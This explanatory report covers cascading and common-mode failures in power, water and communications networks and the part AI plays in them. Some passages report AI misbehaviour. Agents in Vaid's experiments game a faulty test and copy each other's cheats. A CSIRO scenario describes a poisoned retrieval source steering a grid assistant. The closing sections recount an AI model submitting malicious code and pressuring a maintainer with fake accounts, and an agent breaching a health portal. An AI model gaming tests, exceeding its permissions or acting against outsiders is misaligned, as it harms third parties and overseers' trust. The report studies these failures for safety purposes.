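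In the model, each station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node (a station or a computer) works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected part of its own network. Removing some stations at random disables their partner computers. These losses split both networks into pieces, and any node outside the main connected part of its network fails. Each new failure also disables the node's partner, which splits the networks further. This continues until no more nodes fail or almost none are left.

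How much damage a network with random links can survive depends on k, the average number of links per node. A single network keeps a working core as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial damage, while the interdependent pair needs about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose 75% of its nodes before the core disappears, but the pair collapses after losing 39%.

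The pair also fails with less warning. As damage to a single network increases, its core shrinks gradually to nothing. In the pair, about 31% of all nodes still work just before the threshold, and slightly more damage leaves almost none working.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with very many links, stop being an advantage when two networks depend on each other. A single network with a few large hubs withstands random failures well, because those failures seldom hit a hub. In an interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

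In this model, a small initial failure can destroy both networks only when they are sparse or already close to the threshold. At 2.5 links per node, losing 2% of the stations is enough, but at four links the loss must exceed a third. The model leaves out batteries, diesel generators and manual controls. It also does not represent time, so it cannot show whether the collapse takes seconds or days.

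Later work qualified this result. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, repeats the contrast between gradual breakdown in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones. But Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that weakening the dependence between the networks makes the collapse gradual. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017), which cites their finding, belongs to a line of models in which a node can draw on several suppliers. Whether a real pair of networks would collapse suddenly therefore depends on details that engineers can check, such as how many telephone exchanges have their own generators.

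### One weakness in many places

Common-mode failures share a cause, so their probabilities can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Suppose ten operators each have a 0.01 probability of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so it effectively never happens. If instead a tenth of each operator's failures come from a cause that hits all ten at once, that probability rises to about 0.001, or roughly once in three years.

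Each operator still fails on one day in a hundred, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal no difference. Even if only one failure in a thousand had a shared cause, a joint failure would be 10¹⁵ times more likely than if failures were independent. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities to show that a disaster cannot happen is relying almost entirely on the assumption that failures are independent.

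The clearest recent example is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, makes software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system to detect attacks. It sent out an update that made the software look for a 21st item of data where only 20 existed, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to restart them by hand.

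No computer crashed another, so R for the crash itself was zero, and the branching model would have predicted a single failure. But the crashes set off cascades. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up with the changes. A shared cause can start thousands of separate cascades at once, which is worse than a shared cause or a cascade alone because the people who would normally help their neighbours are busy with the same problem.

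### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Organisations that use the same AI model share its defects. It is less clear whether organisations that use different models fail independently. Researchers have tested this mainly with language models, by checking whether different models get the same questions wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

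Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would mislead people too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a fairer one, the number of shared errors expected if the models erred independently. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the baseline predicted fewer than one such item.

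Kohli expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. By his estimate, panels of people on the same material were equivalent to about twice as many independent votes as the panel of models. Some of the overlap in errors therefore comes from hard questions, but the models' errors overlap a good deal more than people's do.

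Pairwise correlations can understate the risk that all models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. The size of this excess is uncertain because the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a much smaller exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models, lists flawed questions, shared training biases and shared misconceptions among the possible explanations for shared errors.

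The overlap also limits the value of asking a second model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed their top-ranked quarter of applicants. About 0.3% of applicants got no interviews when the firms ranked them at random, compared with about 20% when each firm used a randomly chosen language model. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so error may not explain the whole difference. But the simulation shows how firms can all turn away the same people without communicating.

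None of these experiments measures how often power companies or banks would fail together. Many of their AI systems are small forecasting or control models trained on each company's own data, and a shared mistake does harm only if several organisations face the same situation at about the same time. But the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that using a different brand of language model ensures an independent judgement.

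### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI models can also influence each other directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to find out whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. He gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. He told them not to write code that special-cased a test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

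When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading, because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to do it. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

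Vaid built networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

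A shared weakness also contributed to what looks like a cascade. About 21 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted (11%) cheated early on, but only six agents could see the planted cheater's code in the first round, so most of the early cheats must have started independently. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty, which suggests that seeing honest attempts fail can prompt cheating. The agents all ran the same model under the same pressure, so many were prone to cheat before they saw another agent do it.

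The results vary too much between models and tasks to give a general rate of spread. About four-fifths of the agents ran a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with earlier models, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more than GPT-5.5. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. The experiments do show that testing an agent alone can miss behaviour that appears once it sees what other agents have done.

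### Ways to stop the spread, and their costs

Using different products protects against a shared defect. In the CrowdStrike outage, organisations with a different security product kept their computers running. But diversity makes small failures more common. Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If a single shared component causes all their failures, all ten fail together on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, at least one operator fails on nearly 10% of days, but all ten almost never fail at once. Independent failures are usually much better for society. For an individual company, though, diversity means vetting more suppliers, training staff on more systems and perhaps accepting a worse product, while most of the benefit goes to others. Companies left to themselves will therefore probably choose less diversity than society needs.

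Diversity among AI models may also achieve little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of models on false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

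The formula they use explains the small effect:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces them to about 2%. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than a less correlated one. A different kind of check, such as a physical valve that limits pressure regardless of what the software does, is likely to be more independent than any second language model.

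Staged updates limit how many users receive a defect before somebody notices it. A supplier sends the new version to 1% of customers and waits before sending it to more. CrowdStrike's customers could already delay new versions of its main program, but the faulty update was of a type that went to everyone at once. The company later introduced staged release for such updates. Staging delays updates, which matters most in security, because attackers may exploit a flaw while most customers wait for the repair. It also works only for defects that appear quickly, so a model that fails only in an extreme heat wave would pass every stage of a spring release.

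Isolation reduces R by removing connections or making them easy to close. At R = 1.5, blocking slightly more than a third of the routes by which failures spread brings R below 1, so a system can be much safer without being cut into separate pieces. Pauses help in a similar way by making each step take longer, as a five-second halt in futures trading did during the flash crash of 2010. But isolation also blocks help, so an electricity network cut off from its neighbours can't borrow their power when its own plants stop.

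The same trade-off applies to AI agents, which are useful in teams partly because they build on each other's work. Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat is never marked as accepted, which encourages other agents to copy it. Warnings from honest agents also worked if they came early, keeping cheating in his networks at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat that had not been marked as accepted, but 82% did so when it had.

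## How breakdowns spread through power, water and communications

Electricity grids provide the best record of how breakdowns spread, because instruments time each event to the second and governments investigate large blackouts. Official investigators have reconstructed the 2003 blackout in North America and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal in detail. AI caused neither blackout, but both show how much time control-room operators have at each stage of an accident, and so where AI could help or do harm.

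### From one tripped line to a blackout

When a power line trips, meaning a switch disconnects it, its power moves at once to the remaining lines. If a neighbouring line then carries too much, it heats up and sags. A protective relay, a device that detects dangerous conditions, may disconnect that line too, which pushes more power onto the next one. Relays can act in a fraction of a second, but an operator needs minutes to notice an alarm, work out what it means, telephone a power station or another control room and agree on a change.

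People react much more slowly than failures spread, so operators run grids by a rule called N-1, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any one line or generator. After each loss, they adjust the power flows so that the grid could survive another.

The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in its final report (2004), traced the blackout of 14 August 2003 to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators did not know they needed to act. At 14:14 the company's alarm software stopped working, and nobody in the control room noticed. At 15:05 a major line carrying less than half its rated load touched a tree and tripped. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. The regional coordinator might have caught the problem, but its analysis program was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had fixed a fault and forgotten to switch the automatic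 updates back on.

At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected a fourth major line because its heavy flow and low voltage resembled a short circuit. The failure then spread too fast for anyone to stop. Most of the collapse took about three minutes, starting shortly after 16:10, and about 50 million people lost power. The Task Force found that cutting off some 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have prevented the blackout.

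The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread through rising voltage rather than overload. Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which can raise voltage to unsafe levels.

A panel of 49 experts explained the sequence in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30. The Spanish and French operators took steps to damp a series of oscillations. These steps also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed ratio of active to reactive power, so they did nothing to correct the voltage. Some conventional power stations strayed from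 their reactive power targets and faced no financial consequence for doing so.

At 12:32:57, plants around Granada producing 355 MW disconnected. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in five provinces a second later. Plants that had been absorbing reactive power stopped when they disconnected, which raised the voltage again and tripped more plants. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation puts the full blackout at 12:33:29. Grid operators had restored the whole Portuguese transmission system by 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one by 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest.

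The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* reported that the chair of ENTSO-E's board said the findings contained no sign of a cyberattack. The grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning, but these guard against the loss of one component at a time and offer much less protection when a single condition, such as high voltage, can disconnect dozens of plants. The panel found that many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

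Both accidents had a slow phase of about two hours and a fast phase that nobody could have managed by hand. Good advice is very useful in the slow phase. Software that told FirstEnergy's staff at 15:10 that their alarms had failed might have prevented the blackout. In the fast phase, only equipment that acts automatically can help.

Water and telephone networks usually fail later than the grid because they have reserves. A water tower keeps supplying homes after the pumps stop, and many mobile masts have batteries that last for hours. When the batteries run out, power becomes harder to restore, because the crews who restart power stations need to talk to each other. The ENTSO-E panel included communication among the parts of the restoration process that need work. Buldyrev and colleagues left batteries out of their model, but in practice whether a three-hour blackout also causes a telephone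 failure depends on them.

### AI in the control room

How far an AI error can spread depends on the safeguards between the software and the equipment, and forecasting has quite a few. If a model predicts too little demand for the evening, the operator schedules too few power stations, but staff can see actual demand exceed the forecast and call on reserves. If a maintenance model misses a worn transformer, the effect comes weeks later, when the transformer fails. This is an ordinary single failure, of the kind N-1 covers, unless the model has missed the same defect in many transformers.

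When software advises operators, its errors are closer to affecting equipment, because only a person's judgement can stop a bad recommendation from opening a switch. In closed-loop control, the software repeatedly reads a sensor and moves a valve or changes a generator's output without anyone approving each step. An error then affects the equipment immediately unless limits outside the model stop it. The models used this way are currently mostly small and built for one task, since language models are still used largely in business networks.

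Control rooms will probably first use language models to advise operators. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes how this could go wrong. In its scenario, a transmission company buys an AI assistant from a vendor to help staff diagnose faults and plan maintenance. The assistant looks things up in engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and suppliers' notices. An attacker has tampered with one of those sources, but an outdated manual could start the same chain of events by accident.

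During an emergency, the assistant recommends a diagnostic or switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. The operator, short of time and worn down by alarms, accepts it. Even if the action breaks nothing directly, it may change a protection setting or an assumption about which plants will run, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, so checking against them may only make the mistake look correct. Recovery slows further while the company and the vendor work out who is responsible for what.

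The scenario illustrates a framework of five risks:

- AI gives attackers and defenders new capabilities.
- Corrupted data or models get in through suppliers.
- Failures pass from one system to another.
- People lose effective control.
- Organisations cannot respond well enough.

The third of these, which turns bad advice into a system-wide problem, has the least evidence. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept, 157 address new capabilities and only 23 address failures that cross between systems. They attribute the small number to the difficulty of observing such cascades. The scenario is therefore a reasoned guess, with no real example yet from a power grid.

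The scenario shows the problem with the common reassurance that a human makes the final decision, because a human did make the decision in it. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators discounted telephone calls about trouble on their lines because their own screens looked normal. An AI assistant with a fluent but wrong explanation could have made it even easier to ignore the callers.

### When data centres disconnect together

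AI also affects the grid through the electricity its data centres use. Servers tolerate very little variation in voltage, so a data centre that detects a disturbance may switch to its own batteries and generators. This protects the servers, but the grid loses a large block of demand without warning, which leaves too much generation and pushes up both frequency and voltage.

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of demand in northern Virginia dropped off the grid this way. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that all of it came from data centres. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle, while voltage reached 7% above nominal, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. A loss of similar size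 followed on 17 February 2025.

The largest so far came on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW disconnected, more than the output of three typical nuclear reactors. Preliminary findings appear in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), slides from the grid operator PJM and the Virginia utility Dominion. A wire pulled out of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because a joint with badly tightened bolts had overheated. The relays worked correctly and cleared the short circuit within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. Circuit breakers then reconnected the line several times, as designed, to test whether the fault was gone, and each attempt disturbed the voltage again.

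| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line opens, reconnects and trips again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Breakers at each end try again and reopen |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of data-centre demand leaves the grid |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Final attempts; the breakers lock open |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |
| 08:06 | The balance of supply and demand is back within limits |

In *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation on the 2024 loss, Bauer (2025) said that protection equipment at data centres counts voltage disturbances and switches to backup power after the third. The repeated attempts to reconnect the line in 2026 fit that pattern, although the preliminary findings do not mention a counter.

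The first wave was a common-mode failure, since many sites reacted in the same way to the same disturbance. The second was a cascade. PJM explained that the voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, which caused others to disconnect. The second wave was just over a third the size of the first, and no third wave followed. PJM restored the balance in nine minutes, well within the 30 the rules allow, and reported no significant effect on reliability. The data centres reconnected within half an hour.

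This was a near miss at most. The trend is more worrying than the event, because the largest loss more than doubled in two years and operators had no control over it. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said "These data centers are too sensitive" and thinks they disconnect too early. He compared them with the wind and solar plants that used to disconnect during minor disturbances. The owners of the Spanish plants and the Virginian data centres had in effect both chosen to protect their own equipment first and leave grid operators to deal with the consequences.

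None of these accounts separates AI from other computing, and NERC's category of "computational load" also includes cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. A problem more specific to AI is the sharp power swings caused by running energy-hungry models. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that these swings can damage grid equipment, and that data-centre operators rarely have to share data about them.

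NERC has moved quickly, but so far mostly without binding rules. On 4 May 2026 it issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert with seven "essential actions" for grid companies. These include modelling how each data centre's protection behaves, testing new sites at 10% above and below normal voltage, installing fault recorders, and making sure that the grid loses no computational load when relays clear a fault normally. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the advice.

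In July the federal energy regulator gave NERC until 31 December to submit enforceable standards (FERC, *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). NERC's draft standards, published for comment (NERC, 2026), cover connection studies and modelling data, communication with operators, and protection and monitoring. They passed their final ballot in October and would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the regulator in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

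The first set of standards leaves out the most important requirement, a minimum voltage disturbance that a data centre must ride through without disconnecting. PJM expects that requirement in 2027, and until then a repeat of the July 2026 event would not violate any NERC standard.

### Which safeguards have worked

Spare capacity has the longest track record of the safeguards against spreading failures. Grids routinely lose single lines and generators with hardly anyone noticing, because N-1 planning leaves enough capacity to cover the loss of any one component. This protection is weaker when several components fail from a shared cause, as sometimes happens and did in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

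In automatic load shedding, relays disconnect some customers within seconds when generators fail and frequency drops below a set level, so that the rest keep their power. This worked in Britain on 9 August 2019, when lightning struck and several generators dropped out almost together. The energy regulator Ofgem reported in 2020 that about a million customers were disconnected and the rest of the grid stayed up. The relays also fired in Iberia, but the problem there was too much voltage, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines. Defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes are so far only a recommendation from the ENTSO-E panel.

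Independent safety systems, from mechanical relief valves to relays with their own sensors and logic, can act even when the main control software is wrong. The relays in Virginia worked as intended, to the millisecond, and infrastructure companies can trust this kind of protection most. But it protects equipment rather than the grid as a whole, which can still collapse if everything disconnects at once.

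Manual operation works when there is time. Operators in Virginia helped bring the voltage down within minutes, and after the CrowdStrike outage staff restored many computers by hand. In Spain, shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected, and staff could not switch in the rest by hand fast enough. Automation would have been safer than people in this case, which warnings about AI in control rooms tend to leave out.

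Limits on what an AI may command are the least tested of these safeguards. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the AI has narrow permissions, reaches tools only through a checking layer, and stays isolated from other systems. Under this approach, a human must approve important actions, and staff must be able to undo them. For example, a pump controller might let a model choose any pressure between three and five bar and reject everything else. There is good reason to expect such limits to work, because engineers have long put fixed limits on ordinary controllers, but no published incident shows one stopping an AI error from spreading through a grid.

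Human approval is probably the weakest item on that list, because a tired operator may approve a recommendation without checking it. A rule that allows only three to five bar applies however tired the operator is. But the safe range in an emergency may differ from the usual one, so somebody must have the authority to change the limits.

### Who is responsible

The joint guidance by CISA and its partner agencies leaves responsibility for safety with people. It advises operators to find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment, to keep a way of running without it, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The advice is sensible but voluntary, and a small water company has little power to make a large vendor open its product to inspection.

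The EU's AI Act goes further by imposing binding duties on the infrastructure safety components that Annex III classes as high-risk. Legislators postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, vendors must manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Operators must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the vendor if they see a serious risk.

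These duties may leave out much of the AI that matters in a control room. The Act's preamble describes a safety component as something that protects people or equipment but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. Software that schedules power stations is arguably part of running the grid, and the assistant in the CSIRO scenario only gives advice, so both might not count as safety components. Systems already on the market before the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and utilities keep equipment for decades.

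Even where the Act applies, it splits duties between a vendor that doesn't know the local grid and an operator that usually can't inspect the model. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the vendor's duties, which gives it a reason to leave the product unchanged. The vendor could deliver a well-documented assistant and the operator could follow every instruction without either checking whether the manual the assistant reads describes the substation as it is today.

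## AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure

The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 began by accident. An attacker who wants to stop a pump or a generator has to find equipment that outsiders can reach, work out how it operates, break into it and make it do something harmful. AI makes some of these stages much easier and barely changes others.

The usual target is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers. In the summer of 2026, attackers tampered with controllers at dozens of US water utilities, hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days, and US agencies warned that someone was using AI to write attack software for controllers. The public evidence connects these events only loosely, though people often tell them as one story.

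### Where AI saves effort

Finding exposed equipment was already easy before AI because commercial services scan the internet and list the devices that respond. These services sometimes have more information about equipment than its owners do. In a 30 July alert, CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors or installers may have fitted unrecorded cellular modems that routine security scans miss.

AI seems to help most with understanding specialised devices. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks explains that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals. Unusual equipment was fairly safe because few people thought it worth that effort. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security puts the cost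 of an attack that works on only one target at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". He is speaking figuratively, but if the cost has fallen anywhere near that far, having unusual equipment no longer protects anyone.

AI can also help attackers gain access by writing and revising scripts that exploit published flaws. Often they don't need such a script, because the controller still has its factory password or no password at all. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, told Alspach that much of what he sees in industrial attacks requires nothing particularly novel, and that AI mainly makes attacks more numerous and faster.

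The simplest attack with a physical effect is to change a controller's password and lock the staff out, which takes no knowledge of the plant. Causing lasting damage is harder because the attacker has to know, for example, what a pump feeds, how fast a tank fills and what would stop it overflowing. An AI model can explain a stolen control program, but the program may not show that a pipe has a mechanical relief valve. AI probably helps less with understanding the plant than with understanding the controller, though there is little public evidence either way.

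One case shows AI connecting the stages. In January 2026 an attacker who had broken into the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, used Anthropic's model Claude to explore it. According to the security company Dragos, whose account Alspach reports, Claude helped the attacker identify an industrial gateway and a platform for managing control systems, then researched how to get into them. An intruder who knew nothing about industrial equipment could easily have overlooked both.

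### The attacks on US water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The attacks affected utilities in at least 12 states, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the Environmental Protection Agency, reports that the attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Staff could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases could not control it.

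Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so several places told residents to boil their water. Clayton County in Georgia restored normal service within a few hours, after tests showed the water was safe. In New Jersey, staff at two utilities switched to manual operation and customers noticed nothing. CISA later counted more than 100 water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted in July, none of which suffered significant disruption (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026).

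The FBI found that the damage depended partly on whether a utility could still run its equipment by hand. This is good evidence that manual operation is a useful safeguard, at least in water systems.

The attacks on multiple utilities at once look like a common-mode failure. The FBI noted that outside contractors had given several victims similar network setups, so an attacker who got into one could repeat the method at the others.

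Less visible tampering could do more harm. In July, CISA and the FBI described attackers changing a controller's program so that equipment could become unsafe without any warning to the operators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If their screens look normal, staff have no reason to go and check the pump, as they would if they were locked out. Operators in Ohio had the same problem in 2003.

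Most accounts blame Iran, with varying confidence. On 22 July, a few days before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies updated CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which attributes an earlier campaign against controllers to a group affiliated with Iran. The FBI and CISA notices of 30 July on the new wave did not name an attacker. Officials suspected groups linked to Iran, but Minnesota officials could not tell whether a single group was responsible. In August a group calling itself APT Iran, which had strong reason to exaggerate, claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attacks and said it had access to power grids and telephone systems.

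The evidence against Iran grew stronger in the autumn. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces a campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group spent 18 months assembling rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software, according to the summary in IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). In 2023 it mostly defaced screens with political messages. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) reports that it has since moved on to sabotaging computers used for safety and has begun a new campaign against water and energy companies in the US and UK.

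### The British power plant

Much less is known about the British case. The Telegraph reported on 22 August that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant for four days in July. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The government said the wider energy system was never at risk.

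The Telegraph also reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had been told about the incident. Yet The Irish Times (2026) understood that the centre had received no reports of outages from regulated power stations. Both accounts can be true if the plant was too small for the regulations to cover.

The British government had not formally blamed anyone for the attack when Stan (2026) wrote *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. Mueller told Sabin he had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the American and British attacks, but said outsiders did not know what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached. Unit 42's finding that CyberAv3ngers targeted British energy organisations makes the link more plausible but does not prove it.

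A grid planned to the N-1 standard can easily withstand the loss of one small generator. But small plants may share suppliers and remote-access equipment, just as small waterworks do, so an attacker might be able to shut down many at once.

### What the August advisory establishes

The best official evidence that attackers are using AI against industrial equipment is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies published on 19 August. It reports that attackers were using AI to generate scripts against Siemens controllers in the US and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

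The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. They reported no physical damage from the scripts and named no culprit. They also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but gave no figures.

There is little evidence that AI caused the July water attacks. At the end of July the FBI had seen the water attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, whereas the August warning concerned Siemens devices. Hackers linked to Iran had started targeting Siemens controllers too, so the same people may be behind both. But according to IntelFusions, CyberAv3ngers needed no custom malware and probably connected with standard engineering software. A patient group with a budget could have done all of this without AI, but the greater worry is that AI lets groups without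 that patience or money do the same.

### Measured ability

Frenos, a company that tests industrial security, asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which required a complete attack plan. The researchers gave each model an objective and information about a possible target, and the model had to put together the steps.

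Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts evenly, each model made 252, far too many for luck to explain the gap. Refusals may contribute to the gap as well as ability, since a model that refuses to help with an attack would presumably also score badly. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check this.

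The best open-weight model from outside the US succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the best American open-weight model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it later, so these scores may matter more in the long run than the 90% figure.

Frenos sells protection against the attacks it tested, so it has an interest in alarming results. It also tested only planning. An attacker with a workable plan could still be stopped by changed passwords, equipment that doesn't match the drawings, or staff who notice. However, Frenos supplied the target information in a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools would have raised the scores. An earlier report also found that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on the kind of controllers water utilities use, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests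 using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026).

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, accidentally produced evidence from outside a simulation. It was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says no harm resulted.

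### Agents that nobody sent

In the institute's incident, an AI agent targeted a real outsider during what its operators meant to be a test. A month earlier, in a similar incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

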